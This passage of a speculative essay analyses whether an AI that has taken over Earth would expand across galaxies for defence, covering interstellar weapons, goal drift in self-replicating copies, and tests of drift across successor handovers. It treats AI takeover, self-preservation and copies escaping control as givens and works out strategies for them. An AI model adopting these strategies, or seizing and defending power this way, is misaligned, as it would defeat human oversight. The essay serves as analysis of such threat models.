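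The anonymous critique points out that a craft could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas between the stars. This would remove most of the penalty for having to brake, but the sail would glow as the craft slowed down. Wiblin expects an invasion fleet to spend thousands of years braking in full view of the defender. The fleet would then have to build an industry from scratch where the defender has probably claimed everything useful.

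### Stopping a projectile

Anything that moves fast enough to arrive with little warning is also easy to damage. Shulman gives the example of an attacker exploding when it hits a grain of dust. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a collision with a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT.

Natural dust may not be enough to stop an attack. *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight* finds that a fast ship would need a shield at its front, mainly against interstellar gas, but that such shielding does not seem far beyond existing technology. However, *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* treats ships moving at very nearly the speed of light as vulnerable to destruction. A defender could add its own dust, and Wiblin suggests laying minefields of it along the likely routes of attack. An asteroid about 64 kilometres across contains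 enough material to put a one-milligram grain in every square metre of a spherical shell as wide as the Earth's orbit. But the defender would have to keep replacing the grains as they drifted and collided, and an attacker could send easily made projectiles ahead to clear a path.

The defender can also push a projectile off course. Wiblin argues that a laser could melt part of the projectile's surface, blind its sensors and push it sideways, using far less energy than the attacker spent launching it. Because space is nearly empty, a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly hit nothing else.

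The critique replies that deflection takes substantial energy. It estimates that moving a million-tonne projectile far enough aside during its last light hour of travel would take about 10²⁰ joules. This looks too high, because the pressure of the laser light alone could deflect it with about a fifth as much energy. Even if the estimate is right, the projectile carries more than a million times as much energy at 90 per cent of the speed of light, so the defender still uses far less than the attacker.

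The short warning time is a harder problem. A defender that first sees such a projectile one light hour away has about 400 seconds before it hits. A laser beam fired at once would reach it with only about 210 seconds left. If an outpost near the projectile's path pushed it sideways at one metre per second while it was still a light year away, the projectile would arrive about 35,000 kilometres off course, nearly three times the width of the Earth. It could steer back, so the outpost would also have to disable the projectile's engines or sensors. But a satisfied AI could put much of this defence within a few light years of home, without needing distant galaxies.

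An attacker can respond by sending more projectiles than the defences can handle at once. Craft launched from thousands of star systems on different dates could all arrive on the same day, while the defender might have only the weapons near one star.

### Beams, stars and galaxies

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning before it arrives. The attacker has to aim at where the target will be, using information that is already old. The table compares an attack from a nearby star with one from the Andromeda galaxy, using light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre.

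| | From 10 light years away | From 2.5 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when the beam lands | 20 years | 5 million years |
| How far a target drifting at 1 kilometre per second could have moved | 630 million kilometres | 17 light years |
| Width of the mirror needed to focus the beam on a spot 600 kilometres across | About 400 kilometres | About 100 million kilometres |

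According to the critique, the case for defence assumes mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide, which could not focus a beam on a small target in another galaxy. Such mirrors are indeed too small, but at this wavelength they are too small by a factor of about a hundred thousand, not the ten billion given in the critique.

A wide beam could still kill the life on a planet. If a civilization in Andromeda used many mirrors of that size to aim the whole output of one Sun-like star at the Earth, the light would spread over a disc about 58 million kilometres across, but it would still be about a hundred times as intense as sunlight at the Earth. The attacker would know where to aim, because the paths of stars and planets are predictable for millions of years.

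Wiblin therefore advises the defender to leave fixed places. A civilization could take hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of small habitats that keep changing course at random. An enemy in another galaxy could destroy some of them but could not practically hit them all. Wiblin acknowledges that spreading out this way wastes some energy. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who thought easy defence about 80 per cent likely had a related worry, that the most efficient large structures in space may be too slow to dodge attacks, which would force a defender to do without them.

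An AI that wants to run one particular star system as it likes cannot follow this advice, because it could scatter its copies and weapons but the planets it cares about would stay on their orbits. Even if defence has the advantage in a war between galaxies, this AI could still lose the only thing it wanted to keep. More territory would not block a beam from outside, but it could supply the forces for a counterattack, and that threat might deter anyone from firing.

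Single star systems are harder to defend than galaxies. As the table shows, an attacker at a neighbouring star has much fresher information, a smaller area to search and a target that is much easier to focus on. Wiblin argues that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so that an attack across tens or hundreds of millions of light years would be futile. In the inequality for defensive expansion, territory is worth most when a single system would probably fall and a larger territory would probably hold, and these arguments suggest that a whole galaxy is large enough. If they are right, a satisfied AI that could scatter what it valued would have a good reason to settle the Milky Way, but a much weaker one to go further.

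### When a wasteful attack still pays

Attacking can be worthwhile even when the defender has a large advantage. Shulman points out that a star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attacker uses a thousand years of one star's output to capture a similar star and holds it for a billion years, it gains a million times the energy it used. With no energy wasted, a thousand years of the Sun's output could accelerate nearly the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, to half the speed of light.

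A large neighbour can also concentrate its resources on a small one. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 times as much energy as the defender has put into its defences, and a satisfied AI with one star faces a neighbour with 100 billion. Even if the AI has spent a million years of its star's output on defence, the neighbour can spend 100 times that by using the output of all its stars for about nine hours. The neighbour could certainly win, so the AI has to rely on the attack not being worthwhile. If the AI's star has five billion years left, the attack would use more energy than the star had left to produce only if the AI had put more than 50 million years of output into defence. An AI with no other use for the energy might manage this before it met anyone, if it could store energy on that scale.

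An attacker that wants to remove a rival rather than conquer it does not have to slow down or occupy anything, but survivors may retaliate. Korhonen multiplies the chances that the attacker has found the right targets, that it hits them, that it permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no other civilization strikes the attacker to protect itself. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, it still faces an 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack. At 90 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent. Drawing on debates about nuclear weapons, Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 per cent of an attacker's civilization may be enough to deter it.

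Survivors could recover quickly by cosmic standards. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing at 1 per cent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short by those standards. An AI could recover even faster, because it can copy itself. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter an attacker that did not mind losing planets. The four chances are also unlikely to be independent, because an attacker with poor intelligence about its target would probably do badly on all of them.

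### Destroying the prize

A defender that cannot win might still make victory worthless to the attacker. In Shulman's example, the defender drops its stars into black holes, extracts most of their usable energy and uses it to build weapons before the attacker can take over. The attacker then has to fight a better-armed enemy for far less usable energy.

The more an attack uses up, the less the defender has to destroy to make it unprofitable. In Shulman's example, the attacker uses a thousand years of a star's output to gain a billion years' worth. If the defender ruined 99.9 per cent of the star's value, a million years of output would be left, still a thousand times what the attacker used. If the attack used up 100 million years of output, ruining more than 90 per cent would leave the attacker with less than it had used. Scorched earth can therefore add to a strong defence but cannot replace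 one.

The advantage also depends on how fast a star's energy can be used up. Hydrogen is very hard to fuse outside a star, and Shulman notes that if nobody can use up a star's energy faster than the star does, the star stays worth taking for billions of years. Attackers may face the same limit. The leading colonists in Hanson's early model want only what they can use quickly, so they may value a star much less than a paperclip maker would and be less willing to fight for it.

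A satisfied AI that held territory beyond its home system could burn the surrounding stars as an enemy approached, since it would have no other use for them. If it held only its home system, it could do this only by destroying what it was trying to protect.

### Whether the two sides would be equal

The argument that defence has the advantage assumes that both civilizations have already invented everything useful. If physics limits technology, a civilization that reached those limits a billion years ago has no better weapons than one that reached them recently. Korhonen also assumes practical limits, beyond which new inventions no longer make a civilization's home much safer.

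Meetings between mature civilizations might then be the norm. As an illustration, if a civilization takes a million years to reach the limits, and the younger side is equally likely to be any age up to 500 million years when the two meet, the chance that it is still immature is 0.2 per cent. An AI that had just taken over Earth would be much more exposed. Wiblin notes that anything tied to a single planet is an easy target, though he expects people could scatter backups of civilization around the solar system within a thousand years. He also takes Earth's survival as good evidence that no hostile civilization controls a nearby galaxy.

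A satisfied AI that stayed at home for 500 million years might match its neighbour's technology but have only a hundred billionth as many stars, so it would be far less powerful. However, the fleets on the neighbour's front may be out of date. If a front leaves home at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its home civilization sends it a better design a million years later, the design reaches it 100 million years after launch. An AI that had spent that time on research at home might face attackers with older weapons, unless they had done the same research on the way.

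Even if two civilizations were equal, neither would know it. Korhonen argues that two civilizations are very unlikely to be exactly matched, and that an observer could badly misjudge a distant neighbour's abilities from its visible technology. He compares this to a 16th-century invader who sees pleasure boats off a modern beach and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

The critique calls the assumption of equal sides circular, which is partly fair. A war between equals can show that an attacker needs more resources than a defender to achieve the same thing, and this result does not follow from the assumption. But it cannot show how many more resources an attacker would need to win anyway, which a satisfied AI that had stayed small would need to know.

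### What would settle the question

Some of the uncertainty is about engineering, and people or an AI could reduce it without leaving the solar system. Test flights could show whether small craft survive dust at a large fraction of the speed of light, and how well a magnetic sail slows them down. Experiments could show how narrow a beam a group of separate mirrors can produce, and whether anyone can fuse hydrogen quickly outside a star. Fast fusion would help defenders destroy what attackers want to capture, but it would also help attackers supply the energy for the war.

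Astronomers might also see the outcome of old wars. If defenders usually win, the border between two civilizations should stay near where their fronts first met. If attackers usually win, a few very large territories should gradually replace many smaller ones. But astronomers have not found any such territory, so they have no borders to compare.

An AI that controlled the solar system could stage battles between its own fleets. It could measure the resources an attacker needed to destroy or capture a defended asteroid, then calculate the effect of longer distances. The results would hold only for weapons it had thought of. A civilization that had been developing weapons for a billion years longer might know of others, and the AI could not learn from experiments within the solar system whether the limits it had reached were final.

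## Whether expansion would breed rivals within the AI's own ranks

A satisfied AI that expands for defence has to leave the work to distant copies of itself. If some of those copies came to want territory for its own sake, the AI would have created the kind of rival it was trying to defend against. Unlike an alien civilization, this rival would know from the start where the AI's home was and how its defences worked.

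### Copies out of reach

Suppose the AI posts a garrison 100 million light years from home, and the garrison's goals change. If we ignore the expansion of space, the news takes 100 million years to reach home. A fleet travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light then needs another 101 million years to arrive. By then the garrison has had 201 million years to build weapons, launch its own probes and prepare for the fleet.

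Other garrisons could keep watch instead. If the nearest loyal one is 3 million light years from the rebels, it can notice the change and get a force there within about 6 million years. But the AI can't supervise that garrison either, and an identical copy may have changed in the same way.

### How a copy could come to want territory

The simplest way for rivals to arise is through copying mistakes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses such mistakes to explain why nobody has found alien self-replicating probes in the solar system. No machine makes parts with perfect accuracy, so each probe builds a slightly worse one, and Kowald argues that these errors can grow out of control in any self-replicating system. Errors that only broke probes would leave gaps in the AI's defences, but errors that changed a probe's goals and left it able to travel and build could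 create rivals. In one model borrowed from ecology, altered probes prey on the originals, wipe them out and spread through the galaxy in their place.

Goals could also change when a probe redesigns itself to use unfamiliar raw materials at its destination or to counter a weapon that nobody at home had imagined. Making sure the new design keeps the same goals takes careful checking, and a probe that skipped the checks would finish sooner. The AI is too far away to approve the design in time.

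A probe that learns from experience might come to value holding star systems as an end in itself. Its task is to keep the AI's home safe, but it can't see from the front whether home is safe, so it may adjust its behaviour according to how many systems it holds. Carlsmith thinks competition could reinforce this kind of change, since agents that value power or growth for its own sake may have an advantage.

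At first, nobody would notice if a probe's goal changed from protecting the home to gaining territory, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour for as long as more territory protects the home. The behaviour differs only when the AI's plan calls for the expansion to stop. In an earlier example, defensive expanders stopped after 100 million light years while expansionists went on to 500 million. If one copy at the edge of the smaller region ignored the order to stop, and its descendants eventually filled the rest of the larger one, they would hold 124 of every 125 galaxies, even if they travelled and multiplied no faster than the copies that obeyed. The satiable AI's defensive expansion would then have left nearly everything to expansionists, so the behaviour claim would have made the goals claim true.

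### Hanson's reason to forbid expansion

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson describes a civilization that values unity enough to keep its members at home. He expects our descendants to rely on a strong world government to manage economic competition, overpopulation and changes in values. An independent colony could undo this by letting its population and values change freely and then outcompeting the industries at home. Colonies would be very hard to control because decisions that needed central approval would take far too long, and distant colonists couldn't take part in government as equals without greatly slowing it down.

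A single lasting failure of control could cancel all the successes, because the colony that escaped could go on to fill the universe. Hanson thinks this risk grows as colonies become more numerous, widespread and technologically advanced. A government that valued its own regulations might therefore ban colonization beyond some manageable limit. The ban would greatly handicap the civilization if it ever met a grabby one, but Hanson suggests that a meeting perhaps a billion years away may not matter much next to more immediate concerns.

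Hanson wrote his essay partly as an invitation to storytellers, and he speculates that aliens with such a ban might be behind some UFO sightings, but his reasoning about colonies doesn't depend on that. It applies even more strongly to a satiable AI than to people, because the AI gives up almost nothing by staying at home and has no restless settlers to hold back. One reader objected that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, so no government could prevent every departure for ever. An AI that had built every mind in its territory would find this much easier, though it would still need to make sure that none of its own parts launched a probe.

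An AI that wants to keep its star system for as long as possible does not discount an invasion in the distant future, so it might not accept the last step of Hanson's argument. It would have to weigh the threat from alien rivals that may not exist against the threat from internal rivals that would arise only if it expanded.

### Making exact copies

Shulman's confidence that computers can correct copying errors rests on storing the same information several times, comparing the copies and repairing any differences.

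A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the instructions that set a probe's goals take up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The probe stores several copies, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. For each bit, the probe uses the value that most copies share.

| Stored copies | Expected wrong bits in one probe | Expected wrong bits in a billion probes |
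|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8 trillion |
| 3 | 0.02 | 24 million |
| 5 | 0.00000008 | 80 |
| 7 | Less than a trillionth | 0.0003 |

The error rate is invented, but each extra pair of copies would help almost as much at other low rates. The method fails if one fault damages all the copies, such as a fault in the device that compares them. The inaccurate parts Kowald describes are also harder to deal with than inaccurate data, because a probe can measure each new part against the stored design only with instruments that another imperfect probe built.

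Copying an AI exactly preserves its goals, but later learning or redesign could change them. Whatever goals a current AI system has are spread through its weights, along with its knowledge and skills, so engineers can't lock the goals separately, and further learning changes the weights. An AI built this way could forbid its probes to learn, but they might then be helpless against an unfamiliar enemy. Otherwise it would need a reliable way to improve their skills without altering their goals.

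### Fixing the rules before departure

The AI has to settle any rules it wants its copies to follow before they scatter. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast makes the same point about people. Humans all live on or near Earth now, but our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide beforehand on some things that should be true for all of them.

Lock-in could be quite simple for a satisfied AI, because it wants little from its garrisons. For example, it could give each probe a counter that limits how many more generations can be built. Each new probe's counter would start one lower than its parent's, and a probe at zero could build weapons and sensors but no more probes. The error-correcting method above would protect the counter from accidents, but not from a probe that chose to remove it.

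Some writers doubt that locked goals would survive competition. They argue that agents willing to accept somewhat different successors can adapt and spread faster, and point out that the most powerful human societies today are not those that try hardest to control what their members believe. This is a serious problem for an AI surrounded by adaptable rivals, but a smaller one for an AI that has defeated every competitor on its planet and locks the goals of every probe it launches, because adaptable rivals would then exist in its territory only if a lock failed or aliens arrived.

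### Reaching the galaxies in two or three generations

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to expand that leaves little time for goals to drift. In their scenario, people dismantle Mercury, which they estimate would take about 31 years, and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors power launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. A probe coasts for most of its journey, so a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy to reach than a near one, and stopping on the way would only waste time.

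"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. If the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, even the paper's most demanding launch plan needs only six hours of the Sun's output. If it weighs 500 tonnes, the same plan needs 11,400 years of output, still a short time on a cosmic scale. On arrival, each probe would build its own collectors and launch smaller missions to nearly every star in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes could reach almost every star that is reachable from Earth.

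Armstrong and Sandberg use this to answer Hanson's earlier model, which depends on short jumps and many generations. They think that having only two or three generations would give values far less opportunity to converge on rapid expansion and would make the project easier to control from the centre.

If a variant multiplies slightly faster than the other probes, by a fraction *s* in every generation, its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of (1 + *s*)^*n* over *n* generations. An expansion that crosses a billion light years in hops of 3 million, slightly more than the distance to Andromeda, would take about 330 generations. The table gives the variant's relative growth over that expansion.

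| Advantage per generation | 330 generations | 2 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 27-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.4-fold | 1.002-fold |

The 27-fold growth may not be enough for the variant to take over. If it begins as one probe in a million, it ends as 27 in a million. With a 1 per cent advantage, it would need about 1,400 generations to reach half the population, and those hops would cover more than 4 billion light years. If it begins as one probe in a hundred, however, it makes up about 21 per cent of the population after 330 generations. With a single round of launches, selection has almost no effect in either case.

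The calculation leaves out how often variants arise and whether other probes notice and stop them. If no variant arises, competition has nothing to favour, however many hops the probes make. If probes inspect their neighbours and destroy any that have changed, being different is a disadvantage. But if probes come to value territory because they all learn the same lesson at the front, half of them could change in the first generation, and expansionist goals would spread without any selection.

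Direct launches reduce the number of generations but not the number of probes. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes for each galaxy at 99 per cent of the speed of light, because collisions with dust would destroy many of them. That makes 165 billion probes, any of which could go wrong. If they were all launched at once, though, a rebel would find little empty space to spread into, since the galaxies around it would already have garrisons or would soon receive them.

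Whether probes can cross such distances in one journey depends on how much dust lies between the galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg name as one of the weakest parts of their estimate. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

e^(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area of the probe's front and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they calculate about 31 probes. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion. The AI could then send slower probes, which fewer grains would endanger, or make shorter hops. Shorter hops would bring back the many generations that direct launches avoid.

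### Expanding to stop others from leaving

Armstrong and Sandberg also reach the opposite conclusion from Hanson about how to prevent a breakaway. They think that once a civilization spans several star systems, a few members could escape by heading for the edge of the reachable universe too fast for anyone to catch them. The surest way to prevent this would be for the main group to get there first by covering most of the universe with "police probes", which could stay out of sight and leave the galaxies unused.

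A satisfied AI that never let anything leave home would have no use for police probes. But once it had sent out copies that might rebel, police probes could keep a rebel from finding empty galaxies. The AI would be most exposed if it built a buffer and then stopped, because its distant copies could rebel and expand into the empty space beyond. It could avoid this by banning launches altogether or by settling all of that space. But settling everything would make its safety depend on billions of police probes, which could themselves rebel.

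Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilization confined to one galaxy remains vulnerable to its own wars, and that spreading out reduces this risk. Spreading out could help an AI that needed only one copy of itself to survive somewhere, but it would help much less if the AI cared about a particular star system.

### When the internal danger outweighs the aliens

In the inequality for defensive expansion, *r* is the risk that expansion itself destroys what the AI values, which includes the danger from its own copies. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a hostile arrival made territory worth 0.003 of the value of the AI's goal. If a hostile lineage of copies would capture the AI's home one time in ten, then, leaving aside the resources used, expansion makes sense only if the chance that any such lineage arises is below 3 per cent. If each settled galaxy carries its own independent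 risk, the AI can tolerate less risk from each as it settles more.

| Galaxies settled | Highest tolerable chance of a hostile lineage from each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 116 million | 1 in 3.8 billion |
| 4.1 billion | 1 in 136 billion |

The table assumes that protection from aliens is the same in every row. A larger territory might give more protection, but the gain from each new galaxy would have to be large to match the added risk.

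The risks may not be independent. If every copy has the same hidden flaw, settling a billion galaxies is hardly more likely to expose it than settling a thousand, so most of the danger comes with the first launches. The AI should then stay at home if it thinks the chance of such a flaw is above 3 per cent, or above an even lower threshold, since a general rebellion would probably be harder to survive than a local one.

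A greater chance of meeting hostile aliens would justify more risk of creating internal rivals. If that chance were 50 per cent, territory would be worth 0.15, and the AI should expand even if a hostile lineage were certain to arise, because the lineage would cost it only 0.1 on average. With these figures, the alien threat outweighs any internal danger once the chance of meeting hostile aliens exceeds one in three. In a nearly empty universe, the internal danger far outweighs the alien threat.

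The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Rebels at the edge of the AI's territory would have easier targets in the empty space beyond it, and they might keep aliens out while defending their own holdings. But they might turn back towards the AI's home once the empty space ran out. They could also threaten the home without conquering it if vacuum decay is possible and they could trigger it.

### What tests on AI systems could show

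Recent experiments are only indirectly relevant to these questions. In the *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* project, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro disagreed, which shows that identical weights don't guarantee identical conclusions. But disagreeing in conversation doesn't mean having different goals. Forethought's experiments on risk aversion would be more relevant to expansion if each trained model then trained a successor and testers measured whether the successor was also risk-averse.

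Testers could give an AI system a goal with a clear stopping point, have each system design or train the next, and check after each handover whether the newest one still stopped. The test would be most informative if the successors also had to learn new skills, since exact copying is the easy case. If goals drifted within a few dozen handovers, that would be strong evidence against trusting them to survive a long series, at least for systems built in the same way.

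Success would be harder to interpret. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of drift is below 0.1 per cent per handover, testers would need about 3,000 handovers without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in 136 billion, they would need about 400 billion. Tests could therefore support a small expansion much more easily than a very large one. For a very large expansion, the AI would also need a proof or some other strong reason to think its design could not drift.

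Another experiment could test whether a system that learns to gather resources in order to protect something comes to value gathering for its own sake. Testers could make the protected thing permanently safe and see whether the system kept gathering. They could also plant a few altered copies in a group ordered to inspect one another, and count how many the others caught. The planted copies would have to include some that misbehave only when ordered to stop, because a distant garrison would be least likely to notice those.
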